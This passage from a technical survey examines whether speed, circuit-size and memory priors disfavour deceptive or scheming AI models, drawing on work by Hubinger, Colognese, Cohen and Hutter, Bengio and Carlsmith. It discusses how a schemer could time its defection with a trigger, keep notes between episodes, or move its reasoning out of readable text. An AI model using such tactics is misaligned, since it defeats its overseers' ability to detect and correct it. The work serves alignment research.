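Some readers object to this usage because the Speed Prior is a particular mathematical object, invented for purposes unrelated to deceptive AI. Someone who reads that "the speed prior" might prevent deception could reasonably look for the argument in Schmidhuber's paper. These readers prefer "a speed prior" for the general idea. A related objection is that a prior based on circuit size hardly counts as a speed prior, since the number of gates is itself a kind of description length.

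These complaints matter in practice. The theorems concern a penalty logarithmic in the total time needed to print all the data, whereas arguments about deception usually assume a much heavier penalty on the computation behind each answer, so a proof about one penalty is not evidence for the other.

### Steps, gates, depth and memory

The choice of what to count can change which of two solutions ranks higher. For example, a task with 20-bit questions and yes-or-no answers has 1,048,576 possible questions. One solution is a lookup table that stores every answer. Another is a short program that computes each answer with a loop. Either can also be written as a circuit, which is a network of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The figures for the loop are invented.

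| What is counted | Lookup table | Short program with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Description length in bits | about 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Average steps per answer | 20 | 2,000 |
| Maximum steps per answer | 20 | 5,000 |
| Gates | about 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Depth | about 40 | 5,000 |

The lookup table is faster and shallower, because finding one entry among a million takes only about 20 steps, each halving the remaining entries. The loop has the shorter description and the smaller circuit. The table's circuit has to contain hardware for every stored answer, even though each question needs only one.

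A program's average and maximum step counts can also differ widely. A program that answers 99% of questions in 10 steps and the rest in 5,000 has an average of about 60. If the prior penalizes the average, an agent inside a program could reason at length about one question in a million and barely increase the penalty. If the average covers only training questions, reasoning that starts after training adds nothing to the penalty except the steps the agent uses to check when to begin. Penalizing the maximum fixes this problem, but if answering the hardest question honestly takes 5,000 steps, an agent can use thousands of extra steps on every easy question without increasing the penalty.

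Counting gates avoids both problems, because a circuit contains all its gates whether or not a given question uses them. Gates that go unused throughout training still count in full. This is an advantage of penalising circuit size, and one reason researchers ask whether the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive.

A penalty on depth disfavours simulated universes much less, since work done in parallel doesn't add to depth. Lloyd's limit is 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, which would take only about 10^30 successive rounds if the operations were spread evenly over the bits.

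A prior can also penalise memory use. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) designed a system that works in a sealed room and tries to maximise its reward only until the operator leaves. They wanted it to learn that events outside the room cannot affect that reward. Their proof needs a prior that restricts memory instead of time, and it assumes that a model needs more memory if it also tracks the outside world. But a program can reuse its memory, so penalising memory alone would still allow very long computations that use little of it. A machine with only 400 bits of memory can pass through 2^400 different states, which is more than 10^120.

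### Why time alone is not enough

For ordinary programs, weights based on running time alone can't be scaled to add up to 1, because their total is infinite. A program can include any amount of code that it never reaches, so infinitely many programs stop after ten steps, and all of them would get the same positive weight.

If every program has to read all of its own bits, at one step per bit, its running time is at least its length, and a penalty of one bit per step gives a finite total. This works only because penalising steps then also penalises length.

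Circuit size can be the only penalty in the prior, provided the penalty per gate is large enough, because there are only finitely many circuits with a given number of inputs and gates. In a circuit with 24 inputs and 1,000 two-input gates, each input to a gate can come from about 1,024 places, so specifying both takes 20 bits. Specifying which of 16 operations the gate performs takes another 4. At 24 bits per gate, the whole circuit takes 24,000 bits to write down. Circuit size penalises both description length and computation, so the designer doesn't have to choose how to weigh one against the other. However, nobody has shown that the resulting balance is the one that safety requires.

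### Smallest circuits and fastest programs

Computer scientists can relate circuit size to program speed, but only roughly. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) discusses a measure called KT, which adds the length of a description to the time needed to look up any single answer from it. Unlike Levin's Kt, it counts the time itself and not its logarithm. For a task with m input bits, an earlier theorem by Eric Allender and colleagues gives

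smallest circuit ≤ C × KT² × (KT² + m)

for some constant C, with a similar limit in the other direction. A KT of 1,000 with 20 input bits is therefore compatible with a smallest circuit of about a trillion gates, times the constant.

Such a wide margin is acceptable when asking whether a task needs exponential resources, but it is far too wide for deciding which of two particular solutions a prior would favour. In the 20-bit task, for example, the lookup table is the faster program, while the loop gives the smaller circuit. So a proof that the smallest circuit for a task is harmless would not show that the fastest program for it is harmless too.

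## How strong the penalty on computation should be

Most priors that penalise both description length and computation need a penalty strength, which is the number of bits of description length treated as equivalent to one unit of computation. If it is too low, short programs that run for a very long time still get the most weight, and some of them contain agents. If it is too high, the prior favours a lookup table, which is useless on new questions. Whether there is a safe range in between depends on which programs are being compared.

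### Where the safe range lies

Suppose three programs answer every training question correctly, and the prior ranks them by

cost = length in bits + strength × steps per answer

The lowest cost wins. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Program | Length | Steps | Cost at strength 0.001 | Cost at 0.01 | Cost at 1 | Cost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,010 | 10,200 |
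| Honest predictor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,010 | 2,000 | 21,000 |
| Agent | 600 | 100,000 | 700 | 1,600 | 100,600 | 2,000,600 |

The honest predictor is 400 bits longer than the agent's program but takes 99,000 fewer steps, so it beats the agent at any strength above 400/99,000, or about 0.004. It is 9,000 bits shorter than the lookup table but takes 990 more steps, so it beats the table at any strength below 9,000/990, or about 9.1. The upper limit is more than 2,000 times the lower one, so even a rough choice of strength would probably fall between them.

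A penalty on the logarithm of time works over a narrower range of strengths. The honest predictor wins only if the penalty is between about 60 and 1,350 bits per doubling of time, a 22-fold range. Levin's rate of one bit per doubling is far too low, so the agent ranks first.

Now suppose the task is harder and the honest predictor needs 99,000 steps. The agent still takes 100,000 steps but uses only 1,000 of them for scheming. The honest predictor beats the agent only if the strength is above 400/1,000, or 0.4, and beats the table only if the strength is below 9,000/98,990, or about 0.09. No strength satisfies both conditions. The agent wins up to about 0.094, and the table wins above that. Hard tasks are likely to cause this problem, because an agent uses a smaller share of its computation for scheming as the task gets harder.

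More data would help, because a table grows with the number of answers it stores. If the training questions were numerous and varied enough that the table needed a million bits, the upper limit would rise from 0.09 to about 10, and any strength between 0.4 and that limit would be safe.

A hard time limit would also work in principle. With a fixed penalty per step, the honest predictor can win only if it falls below the straight line joining its two rivals, the agent and the table, on a graph of length against time. At 1,000 bits, it would have to take fewer than about 95,700 steps. A time limit doesn't require this. If the designers allow 99,500 steps and choose the shortest program that finishes, the honest predictor wins, because the agent doesn't finish and the table is longer. But the limit has to fall between the honest predictor's 99,000 steps and the agent's 100,000, and nobody would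 know those figures in advance.

### Memorising answers

A lookup table is the extreme case of a more general problem, which is that a fast program can fit the training data and still fail elsewhere. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of spheres bouncing inside a cube. Suppose that in the training data the spheres collide only with close neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair, because restricting the check to neighbours would take extra code. A faster program checks only the neighbours. With 1,000 spheres and ten neighbours each, that cuts the number of checks from 499,500 to 5,000. The faster program is right throughout training but fails once the spheres start to mix.

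A strong time penalty also favours programs that replace a loop with a fixed number of written-out repetitions. Such a program fails on any question that needs more repetitions than it contains.

Hubinger also replies, on behalf of speed priors, that if the training data include enough mixing, the shortcut fails in training and the prior gives no reason to favour it. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, similarly proposes testing programs on new kinds of questions and rejecting those that fail. A commenter on that post objects that most programs that pass will be the same lookup tables with just enough extra entries to pass.

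The arithmetic supports the commenter. In the first example above, a test that needs 500 extra bits of stored answers makes the table 10,500 bits long and raises the upper limit on the penalty's strength from 9.1 to 9.6. A test used to choose between programs therefore helps about as much as the same amount of extra training data. Only a very large and varied test would change which program is selected.

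Large tables are also slow to read. A commenter on Hubinger's post points out that signals take time to travel, so the time to reach an entry grows at least with the cube root of the number of entries. If a signal passes one entry per step, reaching an entry in a table of a billion takes about 1,000 steps, as long as the honest predictor takes in the first example. A larger table would be both longer and slower than the honest predictor, so it would lose however strong the penalty was.

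Some memorisation is useful. When time is limited, a Go program that has stored good rules of thumb plays much better than one that works out every move from scratch.

### Storing a goal or working it out again

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* applies the same kind of comparison to deceptive models. The post assumes that training has produced a program that searches for good actions, and considers three ways the program might acquire its goal.

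- The honest program stores a goal close to the one that training rewards, and pursues it.
- The simple deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal, which has nothing to do with the task. In every episode it reasons that it must get through training to achieve this goal, works out what training rewards, and does that.
- The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test of whether training is over. The test might be whether it can find the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Until the test succeeds, it pursues the rewarded goal.

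The fast deceptive program stores everything the honest one does, plus a second goal and the test, and it takes extra time to run the test. It therefore scores worse than the honest program at every penalty strength, though perhaps only slightly.

The strength of the penalty matters here because the simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower. It saves the bits needed to store what training rewards, but has to work that out again in every episode. If storing this fact takes 400 bits and rederiving it takes 99,000 steps, the penalties for length and time are equal at a strength of about 0.004, as in the first example.

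The post gives some reasons to expect that storing facts usually takes fewer resources than rederiving them. Finding a fact by search means also considering wrong candidates. In computer chess, matching a few years of human improvements to the programs' rules of thumb takes exponentially more computing power. Rederiving facts could take fewer and fewer resources if a search found a better search method, which then found a better one still. According to the post, this is doubtful, because the original training process could probably have found the better method with a little more effort. The post also describes the whole intuition as vague.

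The chess comparison is weak support because chess is difficult, whereas what training rewards may be obvious. A customer-service chatbot can tell almost at once that people want polite and useful answers. One commenter argues that as programs become more capable, working out the rewarded goal will take a negligible share of their time. The post's writer replies that an honest program could then save space in the same way. "Find out what is wanted here and do it" is a simpler goal than "pursue X, and therefore find out what is wanted here and do it".

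That is a good reply, but it makes the difference between the two programs very small. Even a difference of a few bits matters in an ideal posterior, but it is much less clear that ordinary training would respond to it.

### Whether a goal can be separated from the rest

In the post's sample code, all three programs call the same optimising function and give it different goals. A commenter objects that nobody knows how to train a general problem-solver that has no goals of its own and accepts any goal it is given. The function is also an optimiser, so the code explains one optimiser using another.

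The post's writer replies that the code is only a simplification. If a goal really consists of many habits and rules of thumb spread throughout the program, a deceptive program would need one set for its own goal and another for the task, which would make it even longer. Switching between the two goals would also be hard.

The reply deals with only part of the objection. If goals are not separable, there is no reason to think that the honest and deceptive programs differ only by a few hundred bits of goal. The difference in length could be large and favour either program. A deceptive program might not need two sets of habits, because general skills such as planning and predicting people serve almost any goal.

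The same commenter describes an AI trained to guard diamonds, which learns that its trainers judge it through cameras and starts to fool the cameras. The post's writer agrees that the argument doesn't cover this case. The AI is pursuing what training rewarded and has no hidden second goal, so it does no extra reasoning that a speed prior could penalise.

### Raising the time limit slowly

The post also suggests how to train with a speed prior. The designers run the network several times on each question, feeding its output back in as input. They start with a few passes and add more only if performance remains poor. At each number of passes, the network's existing bias toward simple programs should select the simplest one that can do the task within that limit. Both deceptive programs have to carry out the honest strategy and do something else, so the honest program should be the first to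 succeed.

With this procedure, nobody has to choose a penalty strength. In the first example, however, the lookup table succeeds at 10 steps, while the honest predictor needs 1,000. The procedure therefore selects the honest predictor only if the network is too small to store the table or the training data is too varied for a table to work.

The size of each increase matters too. Each extra pass uses the whole network, so a large network increases the available computation in large jumps, as Colognese notes. In the harder version of the task, suppose each pass takes 5,000 steps. After 19 passes the limit is 95,000 steps, too few for the honest predictor to finish. The 20th pass raises the limit to 100,000, which is enough for both the honest predictor and the agent, and the agent's program is shorter. A smaller network would allow finer increases, but might be unable to learn the task at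 all.

Developers already have a reason to limit computation, because with a fixed budget, doubling the number of passes per episode halves the number of training episodes. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* treats this as a natural speed prior. But the budget sets the prior's strength, and there is no particular reason for that strength to fall within the safe range.

### Average and maximum computation

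A limit on the number of passes only sets a maximum, so an agent can still scheme on easy questions, which need fewer passes. Colognese argues for penalising the average computation over the training questions instead, so that planning and checking whether training is over always add to a deceptive program's penalty.

For example, suppose an honest program needs 100 steps for each of 999 easy questions and 5,000 for one hard question. Its maximum is 5,000 steps and its average is about 105. A deceptive program that spends 1,000 extra steps on every easy question has the same maximum, but its average is about 1,104. A penalty of 0.1 bits per step on the average would put the deceptive program about 100 bits behind the honest one. If it spent the extra steps on only one easy question, it would be 0.1 bits behind.

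Colognese describes two ways to penalise average computation. Designers can train a second network to predict how many passes each question needs and allow only that many, or they can attach extra output layers partway through the network and penalise it for answering late. With the extra output layers, an already deceptive network could get more computation by keeping a key part of the answer out of the early layers. Colognese suggests training the predictor separately, so that a deceptive network can't get it to allow more passes.

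The case for the average depends on Colognese's definition of misbehaviour, which includes only computation that contributes nothing to performance. Colognese hopes that every misbehaving program has an honest counterpart that does nothing in place of that computation. This hope fails for the simple deceptive program, which works out what to do by reasoning about training. A counterpart that skipped the reasoning would have to store the goal, which takes 400 bits in the example. The definition also fits malign hypotheses badly, because the inhabitants of a simulated world produce accurate predictions by thinking, so much of their computation contributes to performance. A time penalty can still rule out these hypotheses, but only if some quite different honest program makes the same predictions faster.

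### Memory between episodes

These comparisons assume that an agent starts fresh in every episode. If it can leave itself notes, it only has to work out once what training rewards. Hubinger observes that the time penalty then applies only to looking up the answer.

In the first example, spreading 99,000 steps of reasoning over a million episodes adds about a tenth of a step to each. If reading the note takes ten steps, the agent uses about 1,010 steps per episode and the honest predictor 1,000. The honest predictor now beats the agent only if the penalty's strength is above about 40, but it loses to the lookup table above 9.1, so no strength is safe, whereas the safe range previously spanned a factor of more than 2,000.

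A commenter on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests penalising thinking time per chess move or per predicted word, so that the penalty still makes sense within one long episode. This would discourage long bursts of reasoning, but a note the agent made at the first move would still save time at every later one. The post itself recommends against giving systems memory that lasts between episodes. Another solution would be to count the notes towards the program's length, which would cancel the agent's 400-bit advantage.

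A network's weights also serve as memory, but anything stored in them adds to the description length. An agent that stores its conclusions there therefore becomes the fast deceptive program, which is longer than the honest one.

Scientist AI is designed to avoid the problem. Bengio and colleagues want it to keep no information between queries, so that identical queries always get identical answers. They add that a hidden agent might still try to infer its situation from the wording of a query, so they recommend leaving out any mention of the AI itself.

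### A memory penalty with a proof

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a strong enough penalty makes a system safe under certain assumptions. Their system, BoMAI, runs in a sealed room, and each episode ends before the door opens. At the start of each episode, it picks the world model with the highest posterior weight and uses it to plan.

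The system might pick a dangerous model. It could model the reward as whatever the operator enters, or as whatever number the computer's memory eventually contains. Both models fit the data equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But a system that believed the memory model might trick the operator into leaving the room and arranging for somebody to alter the number.

To rule out such models, Cohen and colleagues penalise memory. A model's prior weight is proportional to

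β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells that it can use during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Each cell costs one bit if β is 1/2 and ten bits if β is 1/1,024. Between episodes, models can use unlimited memory for free. An accurate model can therefore wait until the episode is over to update its picture of the outside world, whereas a model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of them during the episode. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues also treat each doubling of a program's internal states as one more cell, so that a model can't avoid the penalty by storing information in those states.

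The proof groups all the models that use more memory than the true one. The probability that this group keeps fitting the data at least c times better than the true model, however long the system runs, is at most 1/c. The designer can make β small enough that the true model starts with more than c times the weight of the whole group. The chance that BoMAI returns to a model from the group forever is then less than 1/c, or 0.1% if c is 1,000.

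The proof then needs the assumption that every dangerous model accurate enough to survive uses more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only safe models approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

BoMAI still learns with a very small β, because the penalty is fixed at the start while evidence keeps accumulating. Suppose the penalty is ten bits per memory cell, the true model needs a million cells, and a model with no memory predicts worse by a tenth of a bit per observation. The true model starts ten million bits behind and catches up after 100 million observations. A strong penalty therefore causes a long period of poor predictions.

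The theorem does not give a value of β that is small enough in practice, or a date by which BoMAI becomes safe. BoMAI also needs far more computing power than anyone could build. The theorem also depends on the assumption about memory. A smaller β magnifies any difference in memory use between models, so if a dangerous model needs even one cell fewer than the true model, strengthening the penalty makes the dangerous model more likely to win. The assumption also has to cover models in which a simulated agent chooses the output. Such an agent could plan between episodes, when memory use is not penalised, and carry only a short plan into the next one.

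Cohen and colleagues offer what they describe as preliminary evidence for the assumption. For each of ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard, they found the smallest neural network that performed better than the median entry. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks. A task with two variables needed a width of 20, and two tasks with 24 variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600, although a task with three variables needed only 8. But these tasks are unrelated, and the assumption is about modelling a room and the world outside it compared with modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues had found no data on comparisons of that kind.

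### The implicit penalty in Scientist AI

Scientist AI's prior has no added penalty for computation. Bengio and colleagues argue that one arises anyway, because the inference network has limited computing power. A theory's weight depends on how probable it makes the data, which the inference network may have to estimate. That probability is a sum over the many combinations of hidden causes that could have produced the data. A theory that takes a lot of computation to work with may give the data a high probability, but only through a few combinations that are hard to find. If the network finds combinations that account for only a thousandth of the total, its estimate is about ten bits too low, and the theory loses that much weight.

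One argument is that a theory with a hidden agent would lose weight for its computation as well as its length, because any computation the network used to plot a takeover would leave less for making accurate predictions.

The penalty for computation is less certain than the one for length. A sum over some of the combinations can only be too low, but a neural network's estimate of the total could also be too high. The network might also learn that a certain agent always copies the honest predictions until some critical moment, which would let it estimate the theory's fit to past data without simulating the agent in detail.

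The implicit penalty also affects true theories. Quantum physics, for example, explains how molecules behave, but the calculations are impossible in practice for large ones. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to give more weight to the approximate theories of chemistry for large molecules, and to biology for still larger systems. They regard this as a sensible way to choose the right theory for each field.

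Hubinger uses the same example as an objection to speed priors. The equations of particle physics fit on one page but take enormous computation to simulate. Physicists know much faster approximations that give nearly the same results, yet there is no sign that nature uses them. Hubinger adds in defence of speed priors that they may suit living things better, because evolution favours processes that save energy.

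Within a familiar field, a good approximation does little harm. But it may fail under new conditions, like the program that checked only neighbouring spheres, and a guardrail's accuracy matters most for new and dangerous actions. If only a theory that takes a lot of computation predicts some harm, the estimated risk may be too low. Bengio and colleagues propose to estimate how far limited computation could have distorted each answer, and to have the guardrail block more actions when that uncertainty is large. This would help if the system could detect when its estimates were poor.

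The implicit penalty also grows with the amount of data. Suppose the true theory, calculated exactly, loses 1.0 bits per observation, and an approximation that takes little computation loses 1.1. After 10,000 observations, the true theory should be 1,000 bits ahead. If the network's errors raise the true theory's apparent loss to 1.2 bits, it is 1,000 bits behind, and more data of the same kind will widen the gap.

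More computing power would reduce the errors, so Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become more trustworthy as it grows. But it would also weaken the penalty on slow malign theories. With unlimited computing power, only description length would count against them, as in the universal prior. The penalty is therefore not a reliable defence as systems become more capable.

A fixed penalty in the prior would not weaken in this way, and it would be fairer to true theories. A true theory that needs a lot of computation predicts better than approximations that need less, so evidence can eventually outweigh its penalty, whereas a malign theory that only matches an honest theory's predictions can never catch up with it. This advantage disappears if the agent predicts better than every honest theory the system has considered, or if the honest theory needs as much computation as the malign one.

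## Whether trained neural networks favour fast or simple solutions

A designer can write down a prior over programs and calculate which program it favours. But a neural network's solution comes from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce its errors. A speed prior protects a real system only if gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the prior favours. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a forum post about using speed priors for safety, says it is unclear how directly the idea carries over to neural networks.

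### What ordinary training penalises

In a standard feedforward network, every input passes once through the same layers in the same order. A 100-layer network therefore takes the same time to answer whether its last 40 layers are used for scheming or only copy their input forward. Since the time per answer is the same for every setting of the weights, gradient descent cannot make the network faster by changing them.

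Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it reduces errors enough to offset the shrinkage. Ordinary training therefore combines a hard limit on computation time with a penalty that grows with the size of the weights.

Computation can still matter indirectly. A network that uses ten layers for something irrelevant has ten fewer for the task, and it makes more errors if the task needs them. Longer loops also require more weights. A commenter on Hubinger's post *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) points out that a feedforward network needs a separate set of weights for each pass, and training has to find each set independently. A 50-pass loop that a programmer could write in a line or two therefore takes 50 sets.

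Transformers, the networks behind language models, apply the same weights to every word of a text in parallel, so one application doesn't feed into the next. They truly loop only when they write text and read it back, as reasoning models do when they work through a problem before answering. The same weights can then run thousands of times in sequence, and the number of steps varies from question to question.

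### Double descent

Alignment writers first looked for evidence in double descent. Older statistical theory predicts that as a model grows, its errors on new data will fall and then rise, because a large model fits the noise in its training data. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that the errors fall a second time if the model keeps growing. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit all its training data.

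*Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (Hubinger, 2019) describes experiments by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, who found double descent in an image classifier and in transformers that translated German to English and English to French. It also appeared when they trained a network of fixed size for longer. For networks in one size range, training on four and a half times as much data made performance worse, because the extra data moved the interpolation threshold up towards the network's size.

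Hubinger's explanation is that at the threshold perhaps only one setting of the weights fits the data, including the mislabelled examples. Beyond the threshold, many settings fit, and the bias of the training process determines which one results. The resulting models do well on new data, so Hubinger inferred that this bias favours simplicity, and that a larger model can be simpler than a smaller one that fits the same data.

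In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger used this as an argument against speed priors. If a network's size measures its computation, the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest one, which is at the threshold, where performance on new data is worst. In response, he suggested penalising depth instead, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. A commenter added that the double descent experiments vary width, which barely changes the time per answer.

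The argument is weak even against penalties on circuit size. A network's total number of weights does not measure the size of the circuit it has learned, since many weights may contribute almost nothing. Another commenter notes that the peak disappears if developers stop training once performance on held-out data stops improving. Double descent also does not refute Occam's razor. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) shows that a Bayesian method can penalise complex models and still predict well with a very large one, because the prior on the large model's parameters also constrains it.

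### Which kind of simplicity

Training data alone never determine a network's answers to new questions. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. Suppose it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The obvious rule, which leaves every number unchanged, fits these examples and turns 0 into 0. Taking the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits them, but turns 0 into 9. There are 19^16 rules that fit, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. If a trained network answers 0, its design and the way it was trained led it to that answer rather than the others.

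Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured neural networks' preference for simple functions using Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer to a list of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, for example, there are 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2^128 possible functions. They drew a network's weights at random and recorded the resulting functions. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often than others, and the choice of weight distribution made little difference. By combining these frequencies with an estimate of how well functions fit the data, they could accurately predict the results of training with gradient descent.

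This is the best direct evidence of a bias towards simplicity, though it comes from small problems. Sterkenburg warns against reading too much into it, because every predictor favours short descriptions in some language, so a "simplicity bias" means little until somebody specifies the measure. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* similarly complains that people often confuse smoothness with short description length. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. The distinction matters for deception because the usual argument is that agents have short descriptions, and a bias towards smooth functions needn't favour them.

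### Small circuits and short programs

Two recent mathematical results relate the size of a network's weights to more exact measures of simplicity, and they differ for networks with and without loops.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies residual networks, which are feedforward networks in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Jacot defines a measure R that adds up the sizes of the weights, counting a weight more if it affects the output more. One can delete all but about R²/ε² of the connections without changing the output by more than ε. If R is 10 and the permitted error is 0.1, about 10,000 connections remain, up to a constant factor, however large the original network was. The remaining network can be turned into a circuit of roughly that size. Jacot also proves a partial converse, that functions with small circuits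 have networks with low R.

If training minimised R, it would therefore find a fairly small circuit, but perhaps not the smallest. The circuit's size is only guaranteed to be at most about the square of the smallest possible size, so a task that needs 1,000 gates might get a circuit of a million. That bound is far too loose to guarantee that training would select an honest circuit of 50,000 gates over a deceptive one of 60,000. Jacot has also not proved that gradient descent minimises R, which differs from the quantity that weight decay shrinks.

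Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, with a growing working memory, until they halt. Their weights have fixed, low precision. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a function. As K grows, the smallest total weight of a network that computes the function approaches

K / log₂ K

Here the total is the sum of the weights' absolute values, in units of the smallest non-zero weight. The formula has a logarithm because a low-precision weight's value stores only a few bits, while its position in a large, mostly empty grid stores about log₂ K more. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives a total of about 50,000.

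This formula does not depend on running time. Suppose a 500-bit program repeats a 200-gate calculation a thousand times. A circuit without loops needs about 200,000 gates to do the same. At a billion repetitions, the circuit needs 200 billion gates, while the program grows only by the few bits needed to write the larger number. Jacot observes that small circuits and short programs diverge mainly when a solution's running time is much greater than the length of its description. Malign hypotheses that simulate whole worlds are an extreme case, so a bias towards small circuits would work against them, unlike a bias towards short programs. By this argument, reasoning models have less protection than feedforward networks because they reuse their weights at every word.

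Musat's theorem concerns only the best possible weights, which gradient descent may never reach. Musat also found that drawing the weights of very wide looped networks independently at random doesn't reproduce the universal prior. Depending on how often weights are non-zero, either almost no networks have small total weight or almost none ever output anything.

### A limit on time without a price

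Real networks can't loop forever. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, analyses a predictor that averages over programs with fixed limits on length, memory and number of steps. As with other mixtures, its total expected loss exceeds that of any program it includes by at most that program's description length. The limit on steps is a hard cutoff, so a program that stays within it isn't penalised for running longer.

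Bushnaq proves a similar bound for Bayesian learning with neural networks. It replaces a function's description length with the negative logarithm of the share of weight settings that produce nearly the same predictions. If one setting in a million does so, this value is about 20 bits. In an earlier post, *Proof idea* (2025), Bushnaq had suggested that learning with recurrent networks, which reuse their weights in sequence, is equivalent to averaging over such limited programs. The later post is more cautious. Bushnaq expects that programs can imitate networks with little overhead, but thinks the reverse is false for some network designs, and could not prove the reverse for transformers that reason in text.

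In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) make the stronger claim that training an ordinary language model approximates the universal prior, and that predicting the next word approximates Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with that prior. To argue this, they build a program for any text out of the model's weights, a compressed version of the text, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed for continuing it. A model that predicts the text better compresses it into fewer bits, so the program is shorter and has more weight under the universal prior.

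The weakness in Wan and Mei's argument is that they build the model's weights into the universal machine, so the weights add nothing to the program's length. A trillion weights of 16 bits each would otherwise add 16 trillion bits. The construction works for any model that compresses text well, and two models with the same training loss count as equally good approximations even if one is deceptive, so it doesn't show which of them training would select. The calculation also leaves out running time.

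Ebtekar and colleagues also think that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, though they call the evidence preliminary. Even if they are right, no real network can carry out the 10^120 steps of a simulated universe. A more realistic worry is a deceptive model that has a slightly simpler goal but does slightly more reasoning.

### What scheming costs a large network

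In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) tries to estimate how much extra reasoning scheming requires and how much simpler a schemer's goal can be. Schemers are deceptive models that play along in training to gain power later. They have to decide to play along and check when to act, and they may also sabotage their work in the meantime, which they then have to hide. The possible advantage is that almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training can lead to a very simple one.

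To estimate how much extra reasoning a schemer does, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most about 10,000 sequential steps per input, and assumes that deciding to play along takes at least ten. To estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save, Carlsmith assumes that a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, or at most a million per concept. But a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to pass its training, so it saves only the difference between pointing to one concept and pointing to another. If the network had 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any of them.

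| Item | Estimate | Share of the network's total |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reasoning to decide to play along | 10 of 10,000 steps | 0.1% |
| Saving if the goal needs no concept like honesty | 1 million of a trillion parameters | 0.0001% |
| Saving if the goal only points to a known concept | 50 of a trillion parameters | 0.000000005% |

Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal, but calls the calculation hazy. The percentages measure different things, and comparing them requires deciding how many parameters a step is worth, which is the problem of penalty strength again. Fixed depth also weakens the case, because if the task needs only 9,000 of the 10,000 steps, a schemer can use ten of the others without making more errors.

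Carlsmith notes that the estimate may not apply to networks with memory or more loops, and reasoning models have both. A model that writes 1,000 words at 10,000 steps per word takes ten million steps. If it decides once to play along and relies on that decision afterwards, the ten steps are 0.0001% of the total, no more than the larger of the two savings in the table. A model could also store the decision in its weights, but Carlsmith points out that training might then keep the useful habit of doing well and discard the goal that led to it.

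People who worry most about scheming tend to think that a capable model can easily do all the extra reasoning it requires. Carlsmith finds this plausible for deciding to play along, but less plausible for checking when to act. If people monitor a model closely and set traps for it, telling a real opportunity from a fake one could take a lot of thought. Sabotage is harder still, just as a spy in a weapons project takes more risks by damaging the work than by pretending to be loyal.

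If training strongly favoured the simplest possible goal, it should produce schemers with goals unrelated to their training, such as maximising the amount of hydrogen in the universe. Carlsmith doubts that it would produce such schemers, which is a problem for the simplicity argument. The effects of speed and simplicity may both be so small that choices such as when developers stop training or how much space a model gets for its reasoning matter more.

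### Making a network pay for computation

If ordinary training is too insensitive to these differences, designers could add a penalty. The crudest method is to train a small network and then larger ones until one succeeds. Colognese calls this clearly doomed because of the retraining it requires, and says it may also stop at the interpolation threshold. Carauleanu (2021), in *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?*, expects fewer parameters to favour fast solutions and more parameters to favour simple ones, since a larger network makes more solutions available to training.

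A shallower network can still scheme in parallel with its work if it is wide enough. Colognese's extra output layers, a method known as early exit, make it possible to penalise each layer used before the answer. With a penalty of 0.01 per layer, ten layers of scheming before the answer would add 0.1 to the training loss, even if the network has more layers than the task needs. If the penalty is too high, the network stops before it has solved the task, so Colognese suggests starting with a high penalty on late answers and lowering it until performance is good enough.

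For a reasoning model, the natural counterpart is to limit the length of its reasoning or slightly reduce its reward for each word. This restores a penalty on long computation that looping removes, but the penalty applies only to the words. With 100 layers, even a 1,000-word limit allows 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. A strong length penalty might also teach a model to do more of its reasoning inside the layers, where people can't read it. Carlsmith suggests making models plan in readable text instead of internally, putting them under time pressure, and setting more sophisticated traps, which would force a schemer to think harder before acting. All of these measures could make the model less capable, and some amount to using a weaker model.

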